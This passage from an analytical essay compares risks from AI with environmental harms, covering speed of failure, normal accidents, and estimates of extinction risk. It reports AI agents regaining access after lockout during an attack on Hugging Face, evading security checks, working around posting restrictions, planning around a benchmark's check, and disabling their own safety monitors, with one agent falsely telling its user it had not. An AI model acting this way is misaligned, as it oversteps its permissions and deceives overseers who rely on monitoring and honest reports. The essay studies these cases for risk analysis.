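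Most of the agents leading the attack stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators could not determine why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Some noticed that their passwords no longer worked, and one assumed the service was overloaded and waited. Others went back to one of OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator access. METR found that agents often reasoned about evading automatic security checks but seldom about deceiving people. They looked for ways past barriers, but there is little sign that they saw the people behind those barriers as opponents.

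The task may also have encouraged the behaviour, since OpenAI had asked the agents to break into software. Some models are also more persistent than others. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood investigator, attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. The main model involved was an unreleased one that OpenAI described as highly persistent. The 5% figure depends on how many agents OpenAI had started with each model, so it is weak evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was better behaved.

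Other evidence suggests that persistence has increased. IT Brief New Zealand reported on an OpenAI model that was told to share some results only in the company's chat system. The model instead followed the test's public rules and spent about an hour finding a way around the restrictions so that it could post the results on a public website. Earlier models had given up on that part of the job, and OpenAI said they tended to stop at limits of this sort. If so, the tendency to work around barriers can grow as developers train models to finish longer jobs. It is therefore not a fixed property of intelligent systems, and developers might also be able to train it away.

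### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI described two agents that had interfered with systems watching for misbehaviour while doing ordinary programming work. On 3 October an agent using GPT-6.1 Sol switched off automatic alerts to the security team while repairing a testing system, as The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history, and it took this as a reason to stop the alerts too. Three days later OpenAI discovered that a GPT-6 Astra agent moving a program to a new system had removed the program's monitor to make it match another version. The agent then told the user that it hadn't. OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

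ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards and interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent tries too hard to finish its job, but said it had no satisfying explanation. The blogger thezvi is less forgiving of such behaviour in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, where he describes models that get around restrictions to finish a task as showing early forms of instrumental convergence.

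The two descriptions are compatible. Power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense doesn't require hostility, only a goal and an obstacle to it. People also remove obstacles without hostility. The Uber engineers who switched off their car's emergency brake meant no harm, but they still made the brake useless. The false denial is more troubling, because a user who believes it has no reason to look for the missing monitor.

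The remedy still depends on the cause. If the agents misunderstood their instructions, clearer instructions should help. If they have some tendency to avoid monitoring, they might also behave differently in a test designed to detect it. OpenAI is developing such tests. An inspector measuring carbon dioxide from a chimney doesn't have this problem with the gas, although the chimney's owner may behave differently during an inspection.

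### Coherent goals or a hot mess

An AI system could also cause harm without consistently pursuing any goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, examined whether capable models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by taking nonsensical actions that serve no goal. The researchers gave models the same tasks repeatedly and divided the errors into bias, which stays the same across attempts, and variance, which changes.

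Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that answers 14 every time has an average squared error of 16, all of it bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same average squared error, but its answers average 10, so all of the error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second.

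"The Hot Mess of AI" found that, in every task and leading model tested, failures became more incoherent the longer the model spent reasoning and acting. Larger models were more coherent in some experiments and less so in others, so the paper concludes that making models bigger is unlikely to remove incoherence by itself. If this pattern continues, many AI disasters would resemble industrial accidents, and models would be least consistent on long tasks, where a planning system should be most dangerous.

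But the measure can't rule out the harm Carlsmith describes. It is the share of a model's error that is inconsistent, so it could rise while the amount of consistent error stayed the same. And an agent that pursued a different wrong goal on each attempt would score as highly incoherent, even if it pursued each goal skillfully enough to harm people in a single attempt.

The agents at OpenAI were only partly coherent. They duplicated work, quarrelled over shared equipment and made confident forecasts that proved wrong, and several crashed themselves by accident. Yet hundreds of them kept working towards roughly the same end for days, and some noticed and corrected others' mistakes. Studying single models might not reveal this coherence, because a group, such as a company, can be steadier than its members.

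### Rabbits and bacteria

Some environmental harms already change in response to attempts to control them. In 1859 a landowner in the Australian colony of Victoria released two dozen rabbits for hunting, and their descendants spread over much of the continent. In 1950 government scientists released myxoma virus, which at first killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within two years the population fell from about 600 million to about 100 million. But the few survivors bred, and milder forms of the virus spread better because they left their hosts alive longer. A strain that had killed about 90% of wild rabbits killed only about a quarter of the rabbits from a district that had been through seven epidemics.

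Bacteria adapt faster. Doctors began to use penicillin widely in the 1940s, and at one London hospital the share of staphylococcus infections that resisted it rose from 14% in 1946 to 59% in 1948. A study in *The Lancet* estimated that drug-resistant bacteria directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019. Like ozone loss, resistance is an unintended consequence of a useful product, but a remedy against bacteria can stop working because people use it.

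Carlsmith admits that pathogens and computer viruses are a closer analogy to AI than contamination is, since natural selection or a programmer has shaped them to copy themselves, but he thinks they still lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence. Since a harm can therefore resist correction without planning, resistance alone cannot make AI different in kind, and any such difference has to come from foresight.

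Bacteria can evolve resistance to antibiotics, but they can't plan for it. For an experiment published in *Science* in 2016, Michael Baym and colleagues built a dish more than a metre long, with bands of antibiotic that grew stronger towards the middle. Within about two weeks, bacteria had evolved to live in a dose a thousand times stronger than the one that stopped their ancestors. But bacteria that met a very strong dose first, without weaker bands on the way, could not spread into it. Natural selection can't favour a mutation for a benefit that comes only later. A planner can accept a loss now for a gain several steps ahead, as the agents did when they gave up their own runs for information.

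Doctors already exploit this weakness. Suppose one bacterium in 100 million happens to resist one drug, and one in 100 million happens to resist another. Among a billion bacteria in a patient, about ten will survive the first drug, and they can multiply before the doctor switches to the second. If the doctor gives both together, the chance that even one bacterium resists both is about one in ten million. This is a main reason doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once. They can also publish the treatment plan without making it less effective, because bacteria can't read it. The agents at OpenAI had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym, and they planned around the check they thought it contained.

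### Companies that fought regulation

Fossil-fuel companies have foresight, so they are the hardest case for anyone who thinks that planning makes AI different in kind. In 1989 oil, coal and car companies and their trade associations formed the Global Climate Coalition, which lobbied against limits on emissions. In 1995 its own scientific advisers told it that the basic science of the greenhouse effect was beyond denial. In 1998 people from the industry met at the American Petroleum Institute and drafted a plan to convince journalists and the public that climate science was uncertain. Unlike bacteria, they could prepare for regulation that didn't yet exist, and they did so by influencing the people who would decide on it.

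Climate change therefore already involves planners with partial goals who resist correction, and people who want to reduce emissions have had to deal with opponents who adapt. Carlsmith deals with this case partly by definition, since he counts companies and nations as human agents. Elsewhere he gives the more substantial reason that human abilities limit what a company can do and human values guide it in important ways, which would not be true of a company with no people in it.

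Someone leaked the 1998 plan, for example, and *The New York Times* reported on it that April. A company that wants to hide something has to rely on employees who have consciences, families and careers elsewhere. In about 1,300 agent transcripts, METR found no agent that told a human what the others were doing. Training might change this, and an AI system that reliably reported others would be more useful than most whistleblowers. But developers would have to build in this restraint, which companies already have to some extent because their employees are human.

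When a government closes a coal plant, the owner may fight the decision in court. If the owner loses, the carbon dioxide already in the air is still a problem, but a passive one. A power-seeking AI system would both cause the damage and plan how to avoid being stopped. Its makers might want it stopped as much as everyone else does, whereas an oil company rarely wants to stop selling oil.

A process counts as new if older cases would mislead people who try to stop it. Someone used to dealing with CFCs would expect a ban to reduce the damage after a delay, and could be badly wrong about an AI system that plans. Someone used to fighting oil companies would expect evasion and be surprised less often. Carlsmith's argument therefore gives good reason to think that such a system would differ in kind from a pollutant, but much weaker reason to think that it would differ in kind from a company that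 pollutes. How much weaker depends partly on whether fines, court orders and the threat of prison would restrain a machine, since they restrain companies by acting on the people in them.

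## Whether speed changes the problem

Court orders and new laws take time, and there may be less time to respond to AI than to pollution. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, compares climate change to a "soft takeoff", in which AI systems become far more capable than people over several years. He writes that a "hard takeoff" would be like the temperature rising by 100 degrees in a week. That would be almost 200,000 times the present rate of warming. His comparison illustrates how different the two cases could be, but it is not evidence that a hard takeoff will happen.

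People who call AI "faster" may mean that the technology improves quickly, that people take it up quickly, or that a single failure happens quickly. A technology can be slow in one of these ways and fast in another. Nuclear reactors, for example, took decades to spread, but a reactor can melt down in hours.

### How fast AI improves

METR tracks AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. METR had earlier found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

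The rate of growth is better established than the horizons themselves. METR treats the time people need for each task as exactly known, although some tasks had few human attempts or none that succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve the horizons. After reanalysing 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, concluded that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

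Most of METR's tasks are in software, where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not extend to work that is harder to check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

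The gap between tests and ordinary work may be very large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At a success rate of 80%, extrapolations from METR's data gave the same models horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam put the best horizon on real work inside OpenAI at about 12 minutes. Critics have suggested that some of the companies' tasks were impossible, which would make the models look worse than they are. Even so, METR's chart is not a reliable guide to how soon AI could run a factory.

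### How fast people take it up

Individuals took up chatbots quickly. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its release in November 2022. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that 39% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI by August 2024, a faster start than the personal computer or the internet had. But it estimated that generative AI assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

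Businesses have been slower to adopt AI. In US Census Bureau surveys, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to nearly 10% in August 2025. That is still fast compared with factory electrification. The economic historian Paul David described in 1990 how American factories took about four decades to benefit much from electric power. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building.

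Once a company has adopted an AI system, however, a change to it can reach all its users at once. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o reached users within days, and the company could withdraw it almost as quickly, whereas nobody could replace the world's coal boilers in a week. Central control therefore lets a developer spread a fault quickly and also remove it quickly, though the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies.

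### How fast a failure unfolds

The best-documented fast failure of automated systems is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. US share indices, already down about 4% that afternoon, fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and then rebounded almost as quickly. Critch and Russell use it as an example of harm caused by interactions between many companies' trading programs, and put the temporary loss at over a trillion dollars.

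The staffs of the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published their findings nearly five months later. They found that at 2:32 p.m. an investment firm had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and began trading them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This raised the volume, which the program's designers had in effect used as a proxy for demand, so the program sold faster even though there were few real buyers.

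At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Their price steadied when trading resumed, but many individual shares kept falling for a few more minutes, and some sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. The selling program was probably not the only cause. In 2015 US authorities accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash with large orders that he meant to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders.

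Critch and Russell write that people were fortunately able to step in afterwards and reverse the damage. This is true of the cancelled trades, but the fall in futures stopped because a machine paused trading sooner than any committee could have met.

### Why operators fall behind

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow explained why some failures develop faster than the people in charge can respond. He classified systems by two properties. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't readily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the one before, with little slack and few ways to pause or substitute. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a muddle in one department rarely stops the others. A system with both properties will eventually have an accident in which several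 small faults combine. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system works, not because they are common.

His main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Thirteen seconds in, a relief valve that should have closed stuck open. A light on the control panel made the valve appear shut, because it showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close. More than a hundred alarms went off. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. More than two hours passed before someone closed a backup valve, and about half the core melted.

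Something similar happened at the stockbroker Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. A technician had installed new trading software on only seven of the firm's eight servers, and the eighth began running an old, faulty function. Staff promptly tried to stop it, before they knew what was wrong. They removed the new software from the other seven servers, which then ran the faulty function too. According to the SEC, the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

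Perrow saw this as a dilemma as well as a source of mistakes. Complex systems need people on the spot who are free to investigate, while tightly coupled ones need staff who follow set procedures at once, and he doubted that an organization could do both. Researchers at Berkeley replied that some organizations come close. On the aircraft carriers they studied, crews trained constantly, checked one another's work, and let even the most junior sailor halt a landing. Air travel has also become much safer while remaining complex and fast.

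AI agents can make a system more complex and more tightly coupled. They act faster than anyone can read, and several may use the same tools or exchange messages. OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face a week late. But a company partly chooses how tightly to couple its systems, since it can require a person's approval before an agent deletes a database or spends money.

Environmental harm can also be fast. Another of Perrow's cases is Lake Peigneur in Louisiana, where in 1980 an oil crew drilled through the lake bed into a salt mine. The lake drained into the mine within hours, taking the drilling rig with it, though all the miners escaped. AI can also do slow harm, as in gradual disempowerment, so the contrast between slow pollution and fast AI applies only to typical cases.

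### Growth during a delay

Institutions need time to notice a problem, agree on a response and carry it out. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the law came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models.

A problem that doubles every D months grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) during such a delay, where L is the length of the delay in months. World CO2 emissions from fossil fuels roughly doubled between 1960 and 1980, so 20 years is a reasonable doubling time for an environmental example. The other two columns use METR's older and newer figures.

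| Delay | Doubles every 20 years | Doubles every 7 months | Doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | × 1.003 | × 1.10 | × 1.21 |
| 1 year | × 1.04 | × 3.3 | × 10 |
| 3 years | × 1.11 | × 35 | × 1,000 |

Over three years, the slow problem grows by about 11% and the fastest grows about 1,000-fold. To limit the fastest problem's growth to 11%, institutions would have to respond within about 16 days.

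The table shows that a rule written for today's models may apply to very different ones by the time it takes effect, even at METR's older rate. It illustrates only the effect of different rates and is not a forecast for AI. METR measures capability rather than harm, and a model that can do a job ten times as long does not cause ten times the damage. Growth like this also cannot continue for long. Something that doubled every 3.6 months would grow by a factor of about 11 trillion over thirteen years, the time from the first warning about CFCs to the treaty.

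### When people can no longer learn from mistakes

People usually make technologies safe by trial and error. Airlines became safer because investigators studied each crash and manufacturers changed the aircraft. This works only if people can respond before the harm becomes irreparable.

Suppose a harm becomes irreparable ten years after the first signs, and governments need three years to respond. If the harm ran twice as fast, they would still have two years to spare. If it ran four times as fast, it would be irreparable after two and a half years, and the response would come six months too late. Trial and error fails when a harm becomes irreparable before governments can respond, however well people understand the mistake afterwards.

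But a failure can be extremely fast without crossing this threshold. The flash crash took minutes and did little lasting damage, because the exchanges could cancel trades. The SEC approved automatic pauses for individual shares five weeks later, whereas decades of slow warming have not produced a comparable response. A sudden, visible failure that people can repair may be easier to learn from than a slow one.

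Knight Capital could not cancel most of its trades, and a rival took it over within a year. Other brokers still learned from its mistake, because the loss fell mainly on one firm. The threshold argument therefore applies fully only to a failure that is fast, irreparable and so widespread that nobody is left to do better next time.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think there will be much more time than this argument assumes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades. By "normal" they mean this gradual pattern, which is unrelated to Perrow's normal accidents. Researchers first invent a method, companies then build products with it, and users and organizations slowly change how they work. Rapid progress in inventing methods doesn't remove the delays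 in the later stages.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these delays are longest where mistakes do the most harm. One of their examples is a tool that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It missed about two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious. Chatbots are widely used, but Narayanan and Kapoor cite the small share of working hours spent using them as evidence that many people use them only a little.

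In November 2025 they published a joint statement with several people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built "strong AGI", roughly a system that can do nearly everything people can, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They now disagree mainly about when, or whether, someone will build it. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. He welcomed METR's attempt to test them on more creative work and said much more was needed.

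Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case about how fast AI will change hospitals and factories. Their case is weaker on how fast AI can fail, because a technology that spreads slowly can still fail suddenly. For example, the Nasdaq exchange began quoting prices by computer in 1971, 39 years before the flash crash. Some dangers also don't depend on wide adoption. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, for instance, used a model that OpenAI had not released.

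### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

If AI systems do more of the research that produces better AI systems, progress could speed up further. Toner, Beers and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that some people who study this expect fully automated research and a rapid acceleration, while others see a "mundane extension" of software tools that researchers already use.

Evidence from Google DeepMind supports the second group. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reported no significant overall acceleration of the company's AI research. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's capability index had risen steadily, and the company attributed its newest model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment.

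At Anthropic, by contrast, METR found that benchmark progress had accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025. METR thinks AI probably drove much of the gain but has no decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace and adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Anthropic had METR redact some of the evidence, so outsiders can't fully check METR's findings.

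DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, then told the *Financial Times* in late November that AI's help in improving itself had been a major factor in the company's recent progress. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs without people. Both of DeepMind's statements could be true if AI's help kept progress on trend when it would otherwise have slowed. A technical report with figures is better evidence than an interview. Self-improvement would worsen the problem of delay but is not needed to create it, since a quantity that doubles every seven months already grows 35-fold in three years.

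### Faster responses

AI, unlike carbon dioxide, can also help people respond sooner to the harm it causes. In *Import AI 407*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) expects agents to make the internet more dangerous as criminals and governments use them for attacks. Clark thinks one of the best answers is AI that shifts the advantage to defenders, and gives Google's security model Sec-Gemini v1 as an example.

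However, faster defence can also cause fast failures. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update meant to help their computers recognize new attacks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Perrow had warned that safety devices add complexity and can cause accidents themselves.

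AI is also likely to speed up some parts of a response more than others. It can search logs for an intruder in seconds, but a legislature still has to hold a vote, and governments that distrust each other still have to negotiate. When a failure takes only minutes, people have to agree on the response beforehand and build it into the system, as the futures exchange did with its five-second pause. The exchange could do this because it had a simple trigger, a price about to move too far. Developers have no sign as simple that an AI agent is about to do serious harm, and OpenAI has seen agents switch off the monitoring meant to detect it.

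## How great and how lasting the damage could be

How much a late response matters depends on how bad the harm is and whether anyone can undo it. The worst outcome people fear from AI is human extinction. Some people who fear this call it an environmental risk, because AI systems might change the conditions that people need to live.

### AI as an environmental risk

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, funds AI safety research. In EA Global's *Jaan Tallinn Fireside Chat (2018)*, he argued that people can survive only in a narrow range of conditions, and that a change of a hundred degrees, which is tiny by astronomical standards, would kill everyone. Machines need neither food nor breathable air, so he asked why an AI, which "doesn't care about the environment," should "preserve the parameters" that people need.

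In *Would "artificial superintelligence" lead to the end of life on Earth?*, the philosopher Torres (2022) extends the argument to every living thing. Torres imagines that a system far more intelligent than people is told to cure cancer and turns the whole planet into research laboratories. In *AI risk as a global environmental problem*, the mathematician Häggström (2023) proposes that nobody should build a machine they fear might "kill all humans and destroy the biosphere", even if a neighbour might be building one.

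Bostrom calls this danger "infrastructure profusion". McAleese (2022) explains in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that a system trying to make its success as certain as possible might build so many mines and power plants that nothing could live on Earth. On the Manifold podcast in 2026, Tallinn described a slower route, much like the production web, in which data centres outcompete farms for land.

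Waste heat alone could do great damage, but only if people used far more energy than they do now. Their energy use releases about 20 terawatts of heat, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. By comparison, doubling the CO2 in the air traps nearly 4 watts per square metre and would warm the planet by about 3 °C. An economy that used 1,000 times as much energy as today's would release about 40 watts per square metre. If warming stayed in proportion, that would heat the planet by roughly 30 °C, or by less if the energy came from sunlight that would have heated the ground anyway. Data centres alone would have to use more than 400,000 times as much electricity as they did in 2024 to release that much heat.

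In these scenarios the harm is a by-product of industry, as it is with coal, but the need for healthy workers would no longer limit it. Machines share some human needs, such as staying cool, but they could tolerate air that people couldn't breathe.

The argument covers only some of the ways AI might cause extinction. If an AI system killed people with an engineered disease, for example, most other species would probably be better off, so Torres's extension of the argument to all life applies mainly to systems that use up land, air or water. Tallinn also had a political reason for calling AI an environmental risk, though this doesn't make the argument wrong. He thought a shared danger to the environment would unite governments that disagree about human rights.

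### The gorilla problem

People have often wiped out other species while pursuing something else, as when hunters killed Steller's sea cow for food. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell calls the question of whether people could keep control of their future alongside much more intelligent machines "the gorilla problem". Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people do. Farmers and hunters had reduced the mountain gorillas of the Virunga volcanoes to about 250 by 1981. Rangers, vets and tourist money then helped the population recover to about 600 by 2016.

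Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled what happens to mice. Human control over other species also has limits. People struggle to rid cities of rats, for example. And intelligence may not be the best explanation for the control people have, since a person alone, without education or tools, would fare worse than a chimpanzee in many places. Most importantly for Carlsmith, people can steer how AI systems develop, whereas apes could not steer how humans developed.

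AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues add in a 2023 essay in *Noema* magazine that less intelligent species have also wiped out more intelligent ones. Plants spread rapidly in the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, and changed the atmosphere. Scientists think this helped cause a mass extinction that killed about three-quarters of all species, many of which were probably more intelligent than plants.

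This is a good objection to the idea that the most intelligent species always wins, but it is less reassuring about AI, because it means something could cause a mass extinction without being intelligent at all. The gorilla problem is a reason to be careful about building machines more intelligent than humans, but it is little help in estimating how likely they are to cause a catastrophe.

### Estimates of the chance

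In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in 1,000 from climate change and one in ten from misaligned AI. These were his own judgements after reviewing the evidence. McAleese notes that, in his estimate for AI, Ord already assumed people would make a serious effort to prevent the catastrophe.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It tried to improve on one person's judgement by bringing together 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The medians were about 2% and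 12% for the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. Participants debated the risks and could win money for forecasting well and for persuading others, but neither group persuaded the other.

In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the chance of extinction at about 50%. Klainerman also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70% within three years if governments do not regulate AI and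 companies do not agree to slow down.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that also asked about smaller harms. The median expert gave a 62% chance of a major AI harm event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%, so the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk don't come from a general belief that AI is safe.

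### Why the numbers are weak evidence

Weather forecasters learn from how thousands of their forecasts turned out. Nobody has a record like this for human extinction, and skill at short-term forecasting may not carry over to forecasts for the year 2100. In the tournament, the superforecasters and the experts both thought AI was unlikely to reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Two companies' systems reached that score in July 2025.

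The wording of a question also changes the answers. In the 2023 survey, a separate group of researchers estimated the chance that a failure to control AI systems would cause human extinction or disempowerment. Their median was 10%, twice the median for the broader question about AI causing either outcome in any way. AI can't be more likely to cause these outcomes in one particular way than in any way at all, so at least some of the answers can't be taken literally.

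The answers also depend on who is asked. "Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event" put a similar question to the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, and their mean answer before the event was 50.5%. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most, and the question was also slightly different.

Close agreement can also mislead. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the question from the researchers' survey. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers gave. But language models learn from much of the same writing, including earlier estimates such as Ord's, so their answers are far from independent.

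Climate risk is easier to analyse than the risk from misaligned AI, because scientists can test their models against past temperatures and study how people and other species live in different climates. Katzenstein notes that they agree the planet is warming but still disagree about how fast and how much it will warm. Researchers who study misaligned AI have to rely mostly on analogies, abstract arguments and the behaviour of systems that may differ greatly from future ones. Ord himself called AI the most speculative of the major risks in his book.

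Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks much of the gap between the estimates for AI and climate change could come from how well each danger is understood. Suppose that ten dangers each initially seem to have a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. If careful study would lower the figure to 1% for nine of them, it would have to raise the tenth to 91% for the average to stay at 10%. Researchers have studied climate change well enough to lower its figure but have not been able to do the same for AI, so AI's 10% may mostly reflect how little anyone knows.

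Garfinkel doesn't conclude that people should stop worrying. Someone who can't tell whether AI is one of the nine or the tenth still has good reason to worry more about it than about a danger they know to be small. But the gap between Ord's two estimates doesn't show that AI is a hundred times as dangerous as climate change.

### How bad climate change could be

Ord's low figure for climate change rests partly on how much heat people could survive. He argued that even with 20 °C of warming, many coastal areas would never become too hot and humid for the human body to cool itself. Beard and Kemp (2024), in *Existential Change*, object that societies might collapse even if the Earth stayed habitable. Climate change would occur alongside wars, diseases and crop failures, and could make them worse.

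Some researchers think a world with 3 °C of warming might cope well if countries trusted one another and shared technology, but that the same warming could be catastrophic in a world of hostile, unequal countries with autonomous weapons. They therefore want researchers to ask how much climate change adds to the overall risk of collapse or extinction, instead of whether it is an existential risk by itself.

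Beard and Kemp also argue that scientists have neglected the worst cases. Reports by the UN climate panel mention warming of 3 °C and above less often than its likelihood justifies. High warming is harder to study, the Paris agreement has drawn attention to 1.5 and 2 °C, and scientists whom the fossil-fuel industry has accused of exaggerating have reason to be cautious. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues called for research on how warming could lead to famine, war and the collapse of societies. They reported that about 30 million people lived in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C. With high emissions and a growing population, that number could rise to about two billion by 2070.

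The main point of this research is that too few people have studied whether climate change could cause extinction. It does not show that extinction is likely, but it does weaken any comparison of the worst imaginable AI outcome with a middling climate forecast. In the Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021), Tallinn called climate change "very plausibly an existential risk", though probably not within fifty years. He ranked AI higher because he thought it could cause extinction sooner and that well-aligned AI could help with the other risks.

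### Checkpoints on the way to extinction

Richards and colleagues accept that AI could cause extinction but think people would see the danger coming. They write that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment. AI can't yet do any of these alone, because people supply its electricity, chips and buildings. Before AI could do without people, someone would have to automate mining, shipping, chip factories and power stations, along with the trade that connects them. Each step would take years and give people a chance to stop.

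They call these steps checkpoints. Putting AI in control of weapons of mass destruction would be another, and people should oppose that however intelligent the system is. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, the security writer Bruce Schneier also expects new dangers to be visible well in advance. He quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who joked that "really grumpy" machines would come before belligerent ones, and merely annoying machines before those.

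A checkpoint helps only if people stop there. Atmospheric CO2 passed 400 parts per million in the 2010s and kept rising, though every government could see this. Tallinn expects competition to push companies past similar checkpoints with AI.

Richards and colleagues also assume that a superintelligent system would protect people because it needed them. This assumption holds only for a system that puts its own survival first, and many of OpenAI's agents did not. Killing everyone would still be very hard. The research organization RAND examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate changes to the climate in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It could not rule out extinction, but found that an AI system would have to overcome great obstacles to cause it, partly because people are so numerous, widespread and adaptable.

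The checkpoint argument therefore gives a reason to think sudden extinction is less likely, especially while machines still need people to maintain them. It gives less reason to rule out a gradual loss of control, in which each step looks like an ordinary business decision.

Richards and colleagues also compare worry about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad, however unlikely it is. They fear that an imagined catastrophe will take attention from harms that AI already causes. But the case for concern doesn't depend on an infinite loss. Multiplying the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by about eight billion people gives roughly 30 million expected deaths. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save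 five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Almost any passenger would refuse. The remaining objection is that the 0.38% is a guess, so the estimate of deaths is no more reliable than that guess.

### What people could undo

The harms also differ in how long they last and what it would take to repair them.

| Harm | How long it lasts | What repair would take |
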